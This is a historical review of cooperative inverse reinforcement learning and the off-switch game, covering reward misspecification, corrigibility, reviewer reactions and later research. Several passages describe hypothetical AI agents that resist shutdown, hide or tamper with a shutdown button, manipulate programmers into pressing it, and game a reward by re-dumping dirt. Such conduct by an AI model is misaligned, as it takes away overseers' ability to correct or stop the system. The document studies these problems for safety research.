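# Early reception of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the off-switch game, 2016–2019

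## The problem of machine objectives and shutdown before 2016

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without fully knowing what that person wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game played by a human and a robot, which can be any AI system, with or without a body. Both players are rewarded according to the human's preferences, which only the human knows at the start. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by the same four researchers, examines the narrower question of when such a robot would let a human switch it off.

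All four worked at the University of California, Berkeley. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was a doctoral student. Anca Dragan studied how robots can make their intentions clear to people. Pieter Abbeel, who was also at OpenAI, taught robots by demonstration. Stuart Russell, who had co-written the standard AI textbook, opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in August 2016, and the center helped fund the off-switch work.

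### Rewards and hidden information

A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action according to how good it is. Russell and Norvig (2010) gave a simple example in *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of their textbook. A vacuum robot operates in a world of two squares, A and B. At each step it can move left, move right or suck up dirt, and it earns one point for every clean square.

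A Markov decision process (MDP) fully describes a problem like this. It lists the states (the eight combinations of where the robot is and which squares are dirty), the actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. It also includes the reward function and usually a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the present state holds everything from the past that matters for the future. Solving the problem means finding the policy, a rule that picks an action in each state, that has the highest expected total reward.

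The textbook's robot, however, sees only the square it stands on, which makes its problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The robot has to keep a belief, meaning a probability for each state the world might be in, and revise it as observations come in. Suppose it stands on a clean square A and assigns a 50% chance to square B being dirty. Each move loses one point, and a newly cleaned B would earn one point on each of eight more steps. The trip loses one point and earns four on average, so the robot goes. If the chance of dirt were 10%, the trip would earn only 0.8 points on average, and the robot would do better to stay.

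A modeller can include the owner's wishes, as well as unseen dirt, in the hidden part of the state, and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) depends on modelling the wishes this way.

### Getting the objective wrong

An ordinary MDP takes the reward function as given, and a designer can easily write a bad one. Russell and Norvig imagined a designer who scores a vacuum robot by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. The best policy is then to clean up the dirt, dump it all on the floor and clean it up again. Rewarding a clean floor removes this incentive. A designer might still choose the worse measure because weighing dirt is easier than determining how clean a floor is, as a footnote in the first edition of their *Artificial Intelligence* (1995) suggests. Even the better measure may not distinguish a robot that does a mediocre job all day from one that cleans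 hard and takes long breaks, since both can reach the same average.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, had given the general warning half a century earlier. Wiener (1960) wrote in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people who use a machine they cannot efficiently interrupt once it has started should first make certain that the goal they give it is "the purpose which we really desire". One of his examples was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

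"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (CIRL), a paper from Berkeley, opens with a version of Wiener's sentence and calls the difficulty the value alignment problem. The problem is how to match a machine's objectives to those of the people around it, so that its actions add to what they value.

Wiener's 1960 article also considered turning machines off. The difficulty he described was the machine's speed, not resistance to shutdown, since "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He also argued against a belief common at the time, that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. A similar belief was still in circulation in 2015.

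### Learning the objective from behaviour

If people are bad at writing reward functions, a machine might be able to infer one by watching them. Russell posed this problem in 1998 under the name inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds good behaviour by trial and error. Andrew Ng and Russell defined IRL in 2000 as the problem of finding the reward function that someone's behaviour optimises, given a record of that behaviour over time.

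Many reward functions can fit the same record of behaviour. A homeowner who sweeps the kitchen every evening and never touches the garage may want a clean kitchen and not care about the garage, or may like the garage dirty. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because it makes all behaviour equally good. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recount, Ng and Russell computed the constraints that a reward function must meet for the observed behaviour to be optimal. They then used a rule of thumb to choose among the functions that met those constraints, taking the one that put the observed behaviour ahead of the alternatives by the widest margin.

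In 2004, Abbeel and Ng used inverse reinforcement learning for apprenticeship learning, in which a person demonstrates a task and the robot then does it alone. They showed that the robot can perform nearly as well as the demonstrator, as measured by the demonstrator's unknown reward function, without recovering that function.

IRL assumes that the person being observed acts optimally, or close to it. Under a strict version of this assumption, someone who overslept must have wanted to be late. Later versions allowed for random errors, but they still assumed that the person just performs the task while a machine observes.

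### Would a machine resist shutdown?

A wrong objective matters less if someone can switch the machine off. In a 1951 radio lecture that the off-switch paper quotes, Alan Turing mentioned "turning off the power at strategic moments". People began to argue publicly about whether that would work after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. According to Conn (2015), in *The AI Wars*, few AI researchers worried about safety at the start of 2015, but that changed within the year.

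Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain tendencies, including self-protection, unless their designers explicitly counteract them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture from March 2008, illustrated this with a chess-playing robot. Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. Because the robot can't play chess once someone turns it off, it will rate any action that allows a shutdown very low and will act to prevent one.

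Almost any goal, not just playing chess, gives a robot a reason to resist being switched off, even if it has no fear of death. Russell made this point in 2016 with the line that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Similar reasoning applies to changing the goal: a chess robot given a new goal will play less chess, so its old goal gives it a reason to resist the change. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, mentioned exceptions, "perverse" goals such as turning oneself off, but considered them irrelevant to most real systems. He also complained that very smart people still disputed the argument "vociferously", some of them on the ground that it applied only to systems that had evolved.

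Who held the opposite view is less clear than the off-switch paper suggests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote there that some people see no reason for an AI to resist being switched off unless someone has explicitly programmed it to preserve itself. They cited a September 2015 Tech Insider interview with Yann LeCun, then director of Facebook's AI research, which Business Insider republished as *Here's what Facebook's artificial intelligence expert thinks about the technology's future*. LeCun told the reporter that "there is no reason for AIs to have self-preservation instincts", and that AIs would not have destructive emotions unless people built them in. But they were discussing emotions, in life and in Hollywood films, and did not mention off switches. LeCun could be right about instincts without refuting Omohundro's argument, which is about subgoals.

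The other event that *The Off-Switch Game* cited was a debate at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, on June 30, 2015. The paper cited it only on the difficulty of switching machines off, and on that question the disagreement was more direct. Russell told the audience that "Shut them down" was no answer, because a superintelligent system would know that shutdown was among the biggest risks to it and would have thought ahead, according to IDG News Service's *Robot apocalypse unlikely, but researchers need to understand AI risks* (2015). Robert Atkinson, the foundation's president, expected "incredibly intelligent machines but not intentionality" for a very long time, according to CIO's *Will A.I. drive the human race off a cliff* (2015). Russell replied that a system that looks further ahead than its users and has slightly different goals is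 a problem whether or not it intends anything. No panellist in the press reports claims that machines resist only if programmed to.

Manuela Veloso, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made what seems a better objection at the same debate. She said that robots that play excellent soccer in 2050 will know only soccer and won't be able to scramble an egg. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, later argued that this kind of limit holds in principle. According to the post, a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves that its programmers defined, so more computing power will never lead the program to act outside that space to stop someone from unplugging it.

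That is correct about chess programs, because Omohundro's argument requires more than a goal. The machine must also represent its own shutdown and be able to act to prevent it. An ordinary chess program can do neither. A general-purpose assistant that plans in the open world could do both, so it could resist shutdown without being programmed to preserve itself.

### Corrigibility

The most careful early attempt to design the incentive away came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. MIRI announced the work in October 2014, in *New paper* (2014), as a new problem area. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, presented it at a workshop the following January. They called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, and they set four minimum requirements:

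1. The system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

They then reduced the problem to a single button. An agent acts once, sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. It has two utility functions, which are rules for scoring outcomes. N scores the agent's normal work and may contain mistakes, while S rewards shutting down. The obvious design uses N unless the programmers press the button, in which case it uses S.

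An invented example shows why this fails. Normal work is worth 10 points, shutdown is worth 2, and there is an even chance that the programmers will press the shutdown button. An agent that leaves the button alone averages 6 points. If hiding the button loses it only one point, it does so and gets 9. If shutdown is instead worth 20 points, leaving the button alone averages 15, while frightening the programmers into pressing it guarantees 20. Soares and colleagues proved in general that an agent has a reason to prevent the press if the reward for shutdown is too low, and to cause it if the reward is too high, by deliberately doing harm if necessary.

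The repair they examined was a variation on a technique from Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It goes by the name of utility indifference. The designer adds a correction to the shutdown score, which depends on the agent's first action *a*:

f(*a*) = E[N | no press, *a*] − E[S | press, *a*]

E stands for the expected value. In the first example the correction is 10 − 2 = 8, which raises shutdown to 10 points, the same as normal work. Hiding the button still yields 9 points, so the agent no longer hides it. The agent will shut down when told to, and it will not give up any points to change the odds of a press.

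The agent also has no incentive to keep the button working, which violates the fourth requirement. Soares and colleagues described an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines obey a stop command takes even slightly more effort, the agent skips it, because the correction offsets in advance any utility it would lose after a press.

The corrected agent can also have a reason to press its own button, because it rates each action by how well things go when nobody presses the button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 points on heads and nothing on tails, so watching it is worth 5 on average. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, and the agent values the plan at 10 points. Soares and colleagues called this "managing the news" and thought that a different way of reasoning about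 hypotheticals might fix it. They were less hopeful about the compensation method itself, since the compensation that causes the problem also makes the agent indifferent to the button.

So the method gives, at best, an agent that is indifferent to being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues started from this result and looked for a design that would give the robot a positive reason to leave the switch alone. They proposed making the robot uncertain about its objective. Soares and colleagues had already considered that idea and doubted it would be enough. They conceded that an agent unsure of its utility function can learn, but only in the way its programmers specified, and that specification may itself be wrong. For example, an agent told to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans would be willing to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still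 resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

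## The 2016 cooperative inverse reinforcement learning paper and its four conference reviewers

The CIRL paper is about the kind of learning that Soares and colleagues doubted would be enough, and it does not involve off switches. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offered CIRL as a formal definition of the value alignment problem. They presented the paper at NIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, in Barcelona in December 2016.

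### Two complaints about inverse reinforcement learning

A simple approach to value alignment is for a robot to infer people's reward function through inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and then behave according to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in this approach.

One problem with IRL is that the robot adopts the human's desires as its own. A robot can learn by IRL from people's morning behaviour that they often want coffee, but it would not be useful for the robot to want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix. The designer gives the robot the permanent objective of maximising the human's reward, and learning only improves the robot's estimate of that reward. The robot then makes coffee for the person who wants it.

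The other flaw, which is harder to fix, is IRL's assumption that the person just does the task efficiently. The paper calls this "demonstration by expert", meaning that the human acts as if the robot did not exist. But someone who makes a cup of coffee quickly never shows where the backup supplies are, or what to do about a pot left too long on the heating plate. A person who meant to teach would cover these things. Standard IRL does not allow for such teaching, or for the robot to learn by asking what the button with the steam symbol does or by trying to make coffee itself, even if the first pot is undrinkable.

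### The definition

A CIRL game has these parts:

- *S*, the set of world states. Both players always see the current state.
- *A*ᴴ and *A*ᴿ, the actions open to H and to R.
- *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ), the probability that the world moves from state *s* to state *s*′ when H and R take those two actions.
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters. One of them, θ, describes what H actually wants. Only H sees θ, and it never changes.
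- *r*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), the reward function, which depends on θ as well as on the state and both actions.
- *P*₀(*s*, θ), the probability of each combination of starting state and θ. Both players know these probabilities.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1.

The game starts with a state and a θ drawn from *P*₀, and H learns θ. At each step, both players observe the state, choose their actions, see each other's actions, and receive the same reward *r*. The world then moves to its next state. Each player's policy may depend on everything that player has seen so far, and H's may also depend on θ. The optimal policy pair has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

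Because the two players share a reward, H teaches and R learns whenever doing so increases that reward, without being told to. CIRL differs in this from research on optimal teaching, where efficient learning is itself the goal. It also differs from an earlier model of assistance by Alan Fern and colleagues, in which the helper must work out a hidden goal but the person is treated as part of the environment and so has no reason to adapt to the helper.

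Economists have long studied a similar problem between employers and employees, called the principal–agent problem. Employees have desires of their own, so an employer has to find incentives that give them a reason to pursue the company's profit. R has no such desires, and it can act against H's interests only because it doesn't know θ. If designers could write down the correct reward function, they could program it into R.

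### What Theorem 1 saves

Games of this general type are extremely hard to solve. Two players who share a reward but see different things face a decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) gives the example of two robots that push a box together and lose time whenever they communicate. Each robot has to act on its own sensor readings, but its best move depends on what the other will do, which in turn depends on what the other has seen.

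Bernstein and colleagues proved that Dec-POMDPs with a limited number of steps are NEXP-complete, even with two agents. No algorithm can solve all of them in polynomial time, and any algorithm will most likely take doubly exponential time in the worst case. Exact methods for an ordinary POMDP, which has one agent, take only exponential time.

CIRL games avoid the worst of this because the only private information is θ, which H knows and R does not. Both players see the world state and each other's actions.

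The proof of Theorem 1 uses a method from *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012). The method introduces an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step, the coordinator gives R an action and H a rule that lists one action for every possible θ. H then takes the action listed for the true θ. The coordinator never sees θ but knows the rule, so H's action is evidence about θ.

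The coordinator is a single agent solving a POMDP whose hidden state consists only of the world state and θ. According to Theorem 1, every CIRL game has such a POMDP with |*S*| · |Θ| hidden states, and for any policy pair in the game the coordinator has a policy that earns the same total reward. The two-square vacuum world has eight states, so with ten possible values of θ the coordinator's POMDP has 80 hidden states. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state also includes everything each player has privately observed. With two possible observations per step, one player could have any of more than a million histories after 20 steps.

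The theorem also means that R can forget most of the past. All it needs is the current state and its belief *b*, which assigns a probability to each θ. When H takes action *a* in state *s*, R updates the belief like this:

new *b*(θ) ∝ *b*(θ) × πᴴ(*a* | *s*, *b*, θ)

R multiplies the probability of each θ by the probability that H would have taken this action if that θ were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Both players see all the same events, so H can do the same calculation and always knows what R believes.

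The reduced problem can still be very large, because the coordinator has to choose a rule for H that assigns an action to every θ. With three actions and ten values of θ, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible rules at every step, before counting R's own actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this, and called the reduction useful mainly because it shows that CIRL is significantly easier than the general case. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues later removed the exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

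### Paperclips and staples

To compare teaching with expert demonstration, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues split the game into a learning phase, in which H and R take turns acting, and a deployment phase, in which R acts alone. R gets no new evidence about θ during deployment, so by Theorem 2 it can do no better than maximise the probability-weighted average of the reward functions it still considers possible.

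In the paper's example, H needs office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to H and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. H moves first and can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. R watches and then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so H very slightly prefers staples. An expert demonstrator takes the most valuable action and makes two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. R, which expects an expert, can conclude only that θ is below 0.5, and the remaining values average 0.25. At that value, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so R makes 90 staples. H ends up with 92 staples, worth 92 × 0.51 = 46.92.

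H can do better by making one of each. That pair is worth 1, so H gives up 0.02. R expects an expert to do this only if θ is exactly 0.5, so it makes 50 of each, the best choice for that value. H then has 51 of each, worth 51 in total, which is 4.08 more than before.

The same trade pays for any θ close enough to the middle. Having 51 of each is always worth 51, since θ and 1 − θ add up to 1. Having 92 staples is worth 92(1 − θ), and having 92 paperclips is worth 92θ. H is indifferent where these are equal:

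51 = 92(1 − θ), so θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446

51 = 92θ, so θ = 51/92 ≈ 0.554

Between those two values H should make one of each, whereas an expert would do so only at 0.5. This example proves Theorem 3, which states that in some apprenticeship games, H's best response to a robot that expects an expert differs from what an expert would do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to break the assumption their systems rely on.

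The theorem establishes only that such games exist, and in this one the gain from teaching is small. If H always demonstrates as an expert, the average result over all values of θ is 69. Teaching raises it by 25/92, or about 0.27.

### The grid experiment

The gains were much larger in a simulation where H first steered a robot around a grid map and R then took over. The reward at each place depended on how close it was to certain points, which the paper calls features. Both players knew where the points were, but only H knew how much weight each one had in the reward. R inferred these weights with maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method, and then acted on its estimate.

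A program played H in one of two ways. The expert version collected as much reward as it could, which in the map that the paper illustrates meant going straight to the best place and staying there. R learned where the highest reward was, but little else. The teaching version chose the path τ with the highest value of

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the path, so the first term is the reward that H collects. The second term is a penalty that grows as those totals depart from φ_θ, the feature totals that R would expect on average from someone whose weights are θ. The number η sets how much reward H will give up to communicate. On the same map, this version visited both areas of high reward, and R's picture of the map was much closer to the truth.

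Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran both versions on 500 randomly chosen sets of weights, with three features and with ten. They measured regret, the reward R loses by acting on its estimate of the weights instead of the true weights.

| H's demonstration | Regret, three features | Regret, ten features |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 11.3 | 16.1 |
| Teaching | 0.2 | 4.3 |

With ten features, teaching reduced the squared error in R's estimate of the weights only from 15.3 to 13.3. Regret still fell by almost three quarters, so R must have learned more about the differences that affected its choices than about the rest.

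These effects are large, but the "human" was a program that knew which algorithm R was running. The simulation is therefore evidence of how well such a robot can learn from a teacher who understands it, but not evidence that people teach this way.

### Four reviewers

NIPS received 2,425 submissions in 2016 and accepted 568 of them, according to *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017). Reviewers scored each paper for technical quality, novelty, potential impact and clarity, and area chairs made the decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* was accepted as a poster, the usual format. The conference later published comments from its four reviewers, but not the scores they gave the paper. All four rated their confidence at 2 out of 3, meaning that they had read everything and understood it reasonably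 well but did not claim to be experts.

The four reviewers' opinions ranged from mildly favourable to doubtful. Reviewer 1 found the work novel and potentially useful, but wanted an experiment with real data. Reviewer 2, whose opinion was "quite mixed", thought the framework unified several known problems and gave a real insight, but that the theoretical results seemed "quite straightforward" and some proofs "a bit hand wavy". Reviewer 3 did not find the theory particularly deep either, and thought the paper's main value depended on how realistic and important the new model was. Reviewer 4 called the paper well written but its overall contribution "doubtful" in both novelty and technical quality, and disputed two of the proofs.

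The comments about depth were fair. Theorem 1 applies an existing method to a game with only one piece of private information, and a single example with three choices per player is enough to prove Theorem 3. The paper's new contribution was the definition, so Reviewer 3's test was the right one.

The objections to the proofs are weaker. Reviewer 4 thought it was contradictory to say, for Theorem 1, that R can simulate the coordinator, because the coordinator's actions include a rule for H. But the coordinator uses only information that both players have, so R can compute the whole decision, including that rule, then perform its own part and leave H, who knows θ, to carry out the rule.

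Reviewer 4 also called the proof of Theorem 3 mathematically unsound, without giving a reason. The arithmetic is correct, but one step is loose. When θ can take any value from 0 to 1, the chance that it is exactly 0.5 is zero, and Bayes' rule does not determine what R should conclude from an event of probability zero. Limiting θ to 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1 fixes this. R can then justifiably infer 0.5 when it sees one of each, and an H with θ = 0.49 still gains by misleading R slightly.

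Reviewer 1 asked whether H departs from expert behaviour in the same example only because H and R have different abilities, since H can make two items and R can make 90 or more. The review calls this the "coffee supplier" example, apparently a misreading of "office supplies". In this example, the difference in abilities is the reason. If both had the same three options and one turn each, R could copy the expert's choice, which would already be the best one, and H would gain nothing by teaching. But the effect does not always depend on unequal abilities, because in the grid simulation H and R choose from the same moves and teaching still helps.

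Reviewer 2 wondered whether the grid result came from giving R only one demonstration. That seems likely to explain part of it. A single expert path from the middle of the map ends at the best spot and reveals little about the rest of the map, while expert paths from many starting points would reveal more. The experiment did not vary the number of demonstrations, so its results don't show how much of the advantage would remain with more of them.

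### What the published version changed

Reviewer 3 had complained that the first example didn't appear until page 6, and asked how an analysis using plain IRL would differ. The published introduction addresses both points with the coffee examples, which begin on the first page. Reviewer 3 also wanted more on King Midas, whom some readers might not know, and the published paper has one sentence on the myth. Reviewers 1 and 4 had trouble with an undefined symbol in the corollary about R's belief, and the published version states the corollary in words.

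Other complaints had no visible effect. Reviewer 2 asked for a formal definition of the coordinator's POMDP, but the main text still describes it informally and leaves the proofs to a supplement. The reviewer also found it strange that H should know the probability distribution over θ when H already knows θ, and suggested treating *P*₀ as R's prior belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues kept the assumption that both players know *P*₀. They had reason to, since H can't calculate what R believes after a demonstration without knowing what R believed before it.

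Reviewer 4 doubted that the demonstration-by-expert assumption would hold in practice. The paper makes much the same criticism, so the reviewer's doubt was hardly an objection to the paper.

The request for real data also went unmet, since the published experiment is still a simulation. However, Ho, Littman and colleagues presented some relevant data at the same conference in *Showing versus Doing*. They recruited 60 people online for each of two experiments. Half only did a task on a grid, and the other half did it knowing that another person would learn from watching them.

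In the first experiment, the task was to reach one of three goals. Participants who were showing the task chose paths that made their goal clearer. On the trials that tested this, they took such a path 1.82 times out of 3 on average, against 1.05 for those who were only doing the task. In the second experiment, participants crossed coloured tiles, some safe and some costly. Those showing the task walked over more kinds of safe tile and sometimes went in loops for emphasis. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, against 0.10 for those only doing it. A standard IRL algorithm also learned the rewards better from the paths of those showing the task.

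So people teach when they know that someone is learning from them, as CIRL predicts, and IRL software benefits even though it is designed for demonstrators who aren't teaching. The experiments offer less support for the claim behind Theorem 3 that H will give up reward to teach. Participants lost no points by stepping on safe tiles in the second experiment, and Ho and colleagues found no difference in the points that the two groups won. Participants also had human learners in mind, not robots.

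None of the four reviewers discussed long-term safety. The submission was about value alignment, but they judged it as a model of learning from demonstration or of cooperation between a person and a robot, and Reviewer 3 thought the Midas analogy needed explaining. The paper encouraged this reading by mentioning long-term implications for humanity in only half a sentence of its introduction, with a reference to Bostrom, and devoting almost everything after that to games, demonstrations and a robot on a grid. The safety researchers who later praised the paper valued it mostly for the definition.

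### Agreeing on a code

Reviewer 3 also asked for a justification of the choice of solution, a request that proved important. A game can have several equilibria, meaning pairs of policies in which neither player gains by changing its policy alone, and some equilibria can be worth more than others.

The example of paperclips and staples shows the problem. Suppose that H and R use a reversed code, in which two staples mean "make paperclips" and two paperclips mean "make staples". If θ is 0.9, H makes two staples, R makes 90 paperclips, and the result is worth 81.2. The plain code would have given 82.8, but neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The loss is much larger if the players use different codes. If H uses the reversed code and R uses the plain one, they make 92 staples, worth only 9.2.

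Both the submission and the published version put off the question of multiple optimal policies in a footnote. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that finding the optimal policy pair is not the same as "solving" a CIRL game. The optimal pair is the best that H and R can do if they coordinate perfectly before H learns θ, but a real system would have to work without such an agreement, since designers can program R but not H. They saw the question of how two independent players might arrive at matching policies as an important one for future research.

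The question matters because the belief update contains the term πᴴ. R can interpret H's actions only if it knows how H chooses them, and Theorem 1 assumes it does. Hadfield-Menell (2021) returned to the problem in a doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, which treats CIRL as the base case of a wider class of "assistance games". In one of the thesis's models, H does not initially know which of several options is best and has to find out with R's help. The pair can learn as well as is theoretically possible if H uses actions purely as messages, but the result can be arbitrarily bad if R decodes those messages differently from the way H encodes them.

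## What robotics and machine learning researchers did with the model, 2017–2019

The first researchers to build on CIRL took R's model of H from psychology. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) dropped the assumption that H is perfectly rational and has agreed on a policy with R beforehand. All ten researchers worked at Berkeley, and two of them, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, had co-written the original CIRL paper.

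### A cook who teaches

The H in this version is noisily rational, meaning that it usually picks the better action and errs more often when little is at stake. The probability of each action follows a formula that psychologists and economists often use:

πᴴ(*a*ᴴ | *s*, *b*, *a*ᴿ; θ) ∝ exp(β · *Q*(*s*, *b*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ))

*Q* is the total reward the pair can expect after these two actions, given the state *s* and R's belief *b*. The number β sets how reliably H picks the best action. Suppose H must choose between an action that leads to the right meal, worth 1, and one that ruins it, worth 0. H picks the right one 73% of the time if β is 1, and 99% if β is 5.

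*Q* includes the effect of R's later actions, so this H tends to choose actions that inform R, although the formula contains no separate reward for teaching. Fisac and colleagues called such an H pedagogic. Their R is pragmatic in that it uses the same formula to update its beliefs, so it treats each of H's actions as the choice of someone who knows that R is learning. The definition is circular, because *Q* depends on how R interprets H's actions and R's interpretation depends on *Q*. Fisac and colleagues dealt with this by working backwards from the last step, at each step finding a policy for H and an interpretation for R that were consistent with each other.

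The researchers tried the method in ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. The human wants a particular meal but can't or won't tell the robot which. Both can slice and chop, but only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread, and they earn a reward only for the right meal. In one example, the human wants soup, but the robot starts out believing that the human wants salad. The human waits on the second turn, and takes the same actions with either of two robots. The robot that uses standard inverse reinforcement learning misses the hint, and the pair fail. The pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, and it helps to make soup.

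Fisac and colleagues also calculated how often the pair would succeed with four recipes, when R starts with no idea which one H wants.

| H's reliability | Standard IRL | CIRL |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| No errors | 71% | 100% |

No people took part, and in the CIRL games R's model of H was correct by construction. H also teaches in the CIRL games, and R expects it to, while in the IRL games H ignores R's learning and R expects no teaching. The figures therefore don't separate the benefit of H's teaching from the benefit of R expecting it.

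### Removing the exponential factor

Under Theorem 1, the coordinator still has to choose among a vast number of possible rules for the human. Malik and colleagues, another Berkeley group that included three of the original four researchers, found that a planner can discard nearly all these rules without examining them.

Planning works backwards from the end of the game. By the time the planner considers a given step, it already has a plan for what R will do after each action H might take. H knows both θ and the state of the world, so the planner can work out what each action would be worth to H and keep only the best one. Malik and colleagues built this into the Bellman update, the standard calculation that carries values back from one step to the one before:

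α(*s*) = *r*(*s*) + γ · max over *a*ᴴ of Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ) · α′(*s*′)

Here *s* includes both θ and the state of the world, and the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′. α is the value of R's plan, and α′ is the value of the part that R will follow after seeing *a*ᴴ. If H has three actions and θ has ten possible values, the planner compares 30 values in each state of the world, whereas the coordinator had to consider 59,049 rules.

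Malik and colleagues proved that the solution is still optimal. Their method also allows for human error by replacing the maximum with an average over H's actions, weighted by how likely H is to take each one. Those probabilities can come from Fisac and colleagues' formula or any other model in which H's choices depend on what the actions are worth.

In a cooking game with two ingredients and three recipes, the new method was about 3,500 times faster than the standard exact method, taking 0.11 seconds instead of 394.5. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory at 16 gigabytes, while the new one solved a game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. An approximate planner using the ordinary update earned no reward after an hour on a game with five ingredients, but with the modified update it reached the maximum value on one with seven. One of the games the group solved had about 10¹⁰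 states.

The test problems were still small. In a second test, a scientist and a Mars rover took turns steering the rover around a five-by-five grid with four rocks to sample. When each made two moves per turn, the calculation took up to two hours. Malik and colleagues wrote that they remained far from value alignment in the "high dimensional and continuous real world".

### A teaching human matters more than a robot that expects one

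The faster method let Malik and colleagues study good strategies. In one game, H wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. An H who ignores R's learning may start with an ingredient that both recipes need, which leaves R unsure. In the CIRL solution, H signals soup by preparing tomatoes and signals a sandwich by doing nothing, which wastes a turn but avoids confusing R. In games with three ingredients, the CIRL pair always made the right meal, while the IRL pair failed up to half the time.

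They then separated the two changes that the ChefWorld comparison had combined. Some robots expected H to be a teacher, and others expected an expert who ignores R. They paired each kind of robot with each kind of H. The results below are for four recipes and for robots that expected H to make no errors.

| What H does | R expects a teacher | R expects an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches, no errors | 100% | 100% |
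| Teaches, some errors | 96% | 97% |
| Ignores R's learning, no errors | 74% | 70% |
| Ignores R's learning, some errors | 36% | 38% |

Almost all the benefit came from H's teaching. A robot designed for ordinary demonstrations did as well with a teacher as one designed to be taught, which fits Ho and colleagues' finding that standard IRL software learns better from people who are trying to show it a task. But a robot that expected an error-prone expert succeeded only about 75% of the time when H was teaching. In the ChefWorld soup example, too, R's interpretation decided the result, so how much each player contributes depends on the game.

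Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study to test whether real people would teach a robot. The 12 participants were aged 18 to 25, and ten had a technical background. Each cooked with two virtual robots and had two steps to finish a recipe. The experimenter told them which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer". Overall, the student, which used CIRL, did only marginally better than the observer (p = 0.08). The two did about equally well with two, three or four possible recipes, but the student did significantly better with five. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the student.

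The result for five recipes comes from one attempt per person with each robot, and the labels "student" and "observer" may have influenced the ratings. The main text's description of the study as "very preliminary" is more accurate than the appendix's description of the evidence as strong. Many participants said they had acted much the same with both robots. One described picking ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible, whichever robot was watching.

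### Learning from comparisons instead

Most of the field used a simpler method, in which people judge a machine's behaviour and the machine learns a reward function from their judgements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed that this could work with neural networks on fairly complex tasks.

Their system repeatedly shows a person two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asks which is better. A neural network, the reward model, learns to assign rewards that predict the answers. It assumes that the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

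exp(*r̂*₁) / (exp(*r̂*₁) + exp(*r̂*₂))

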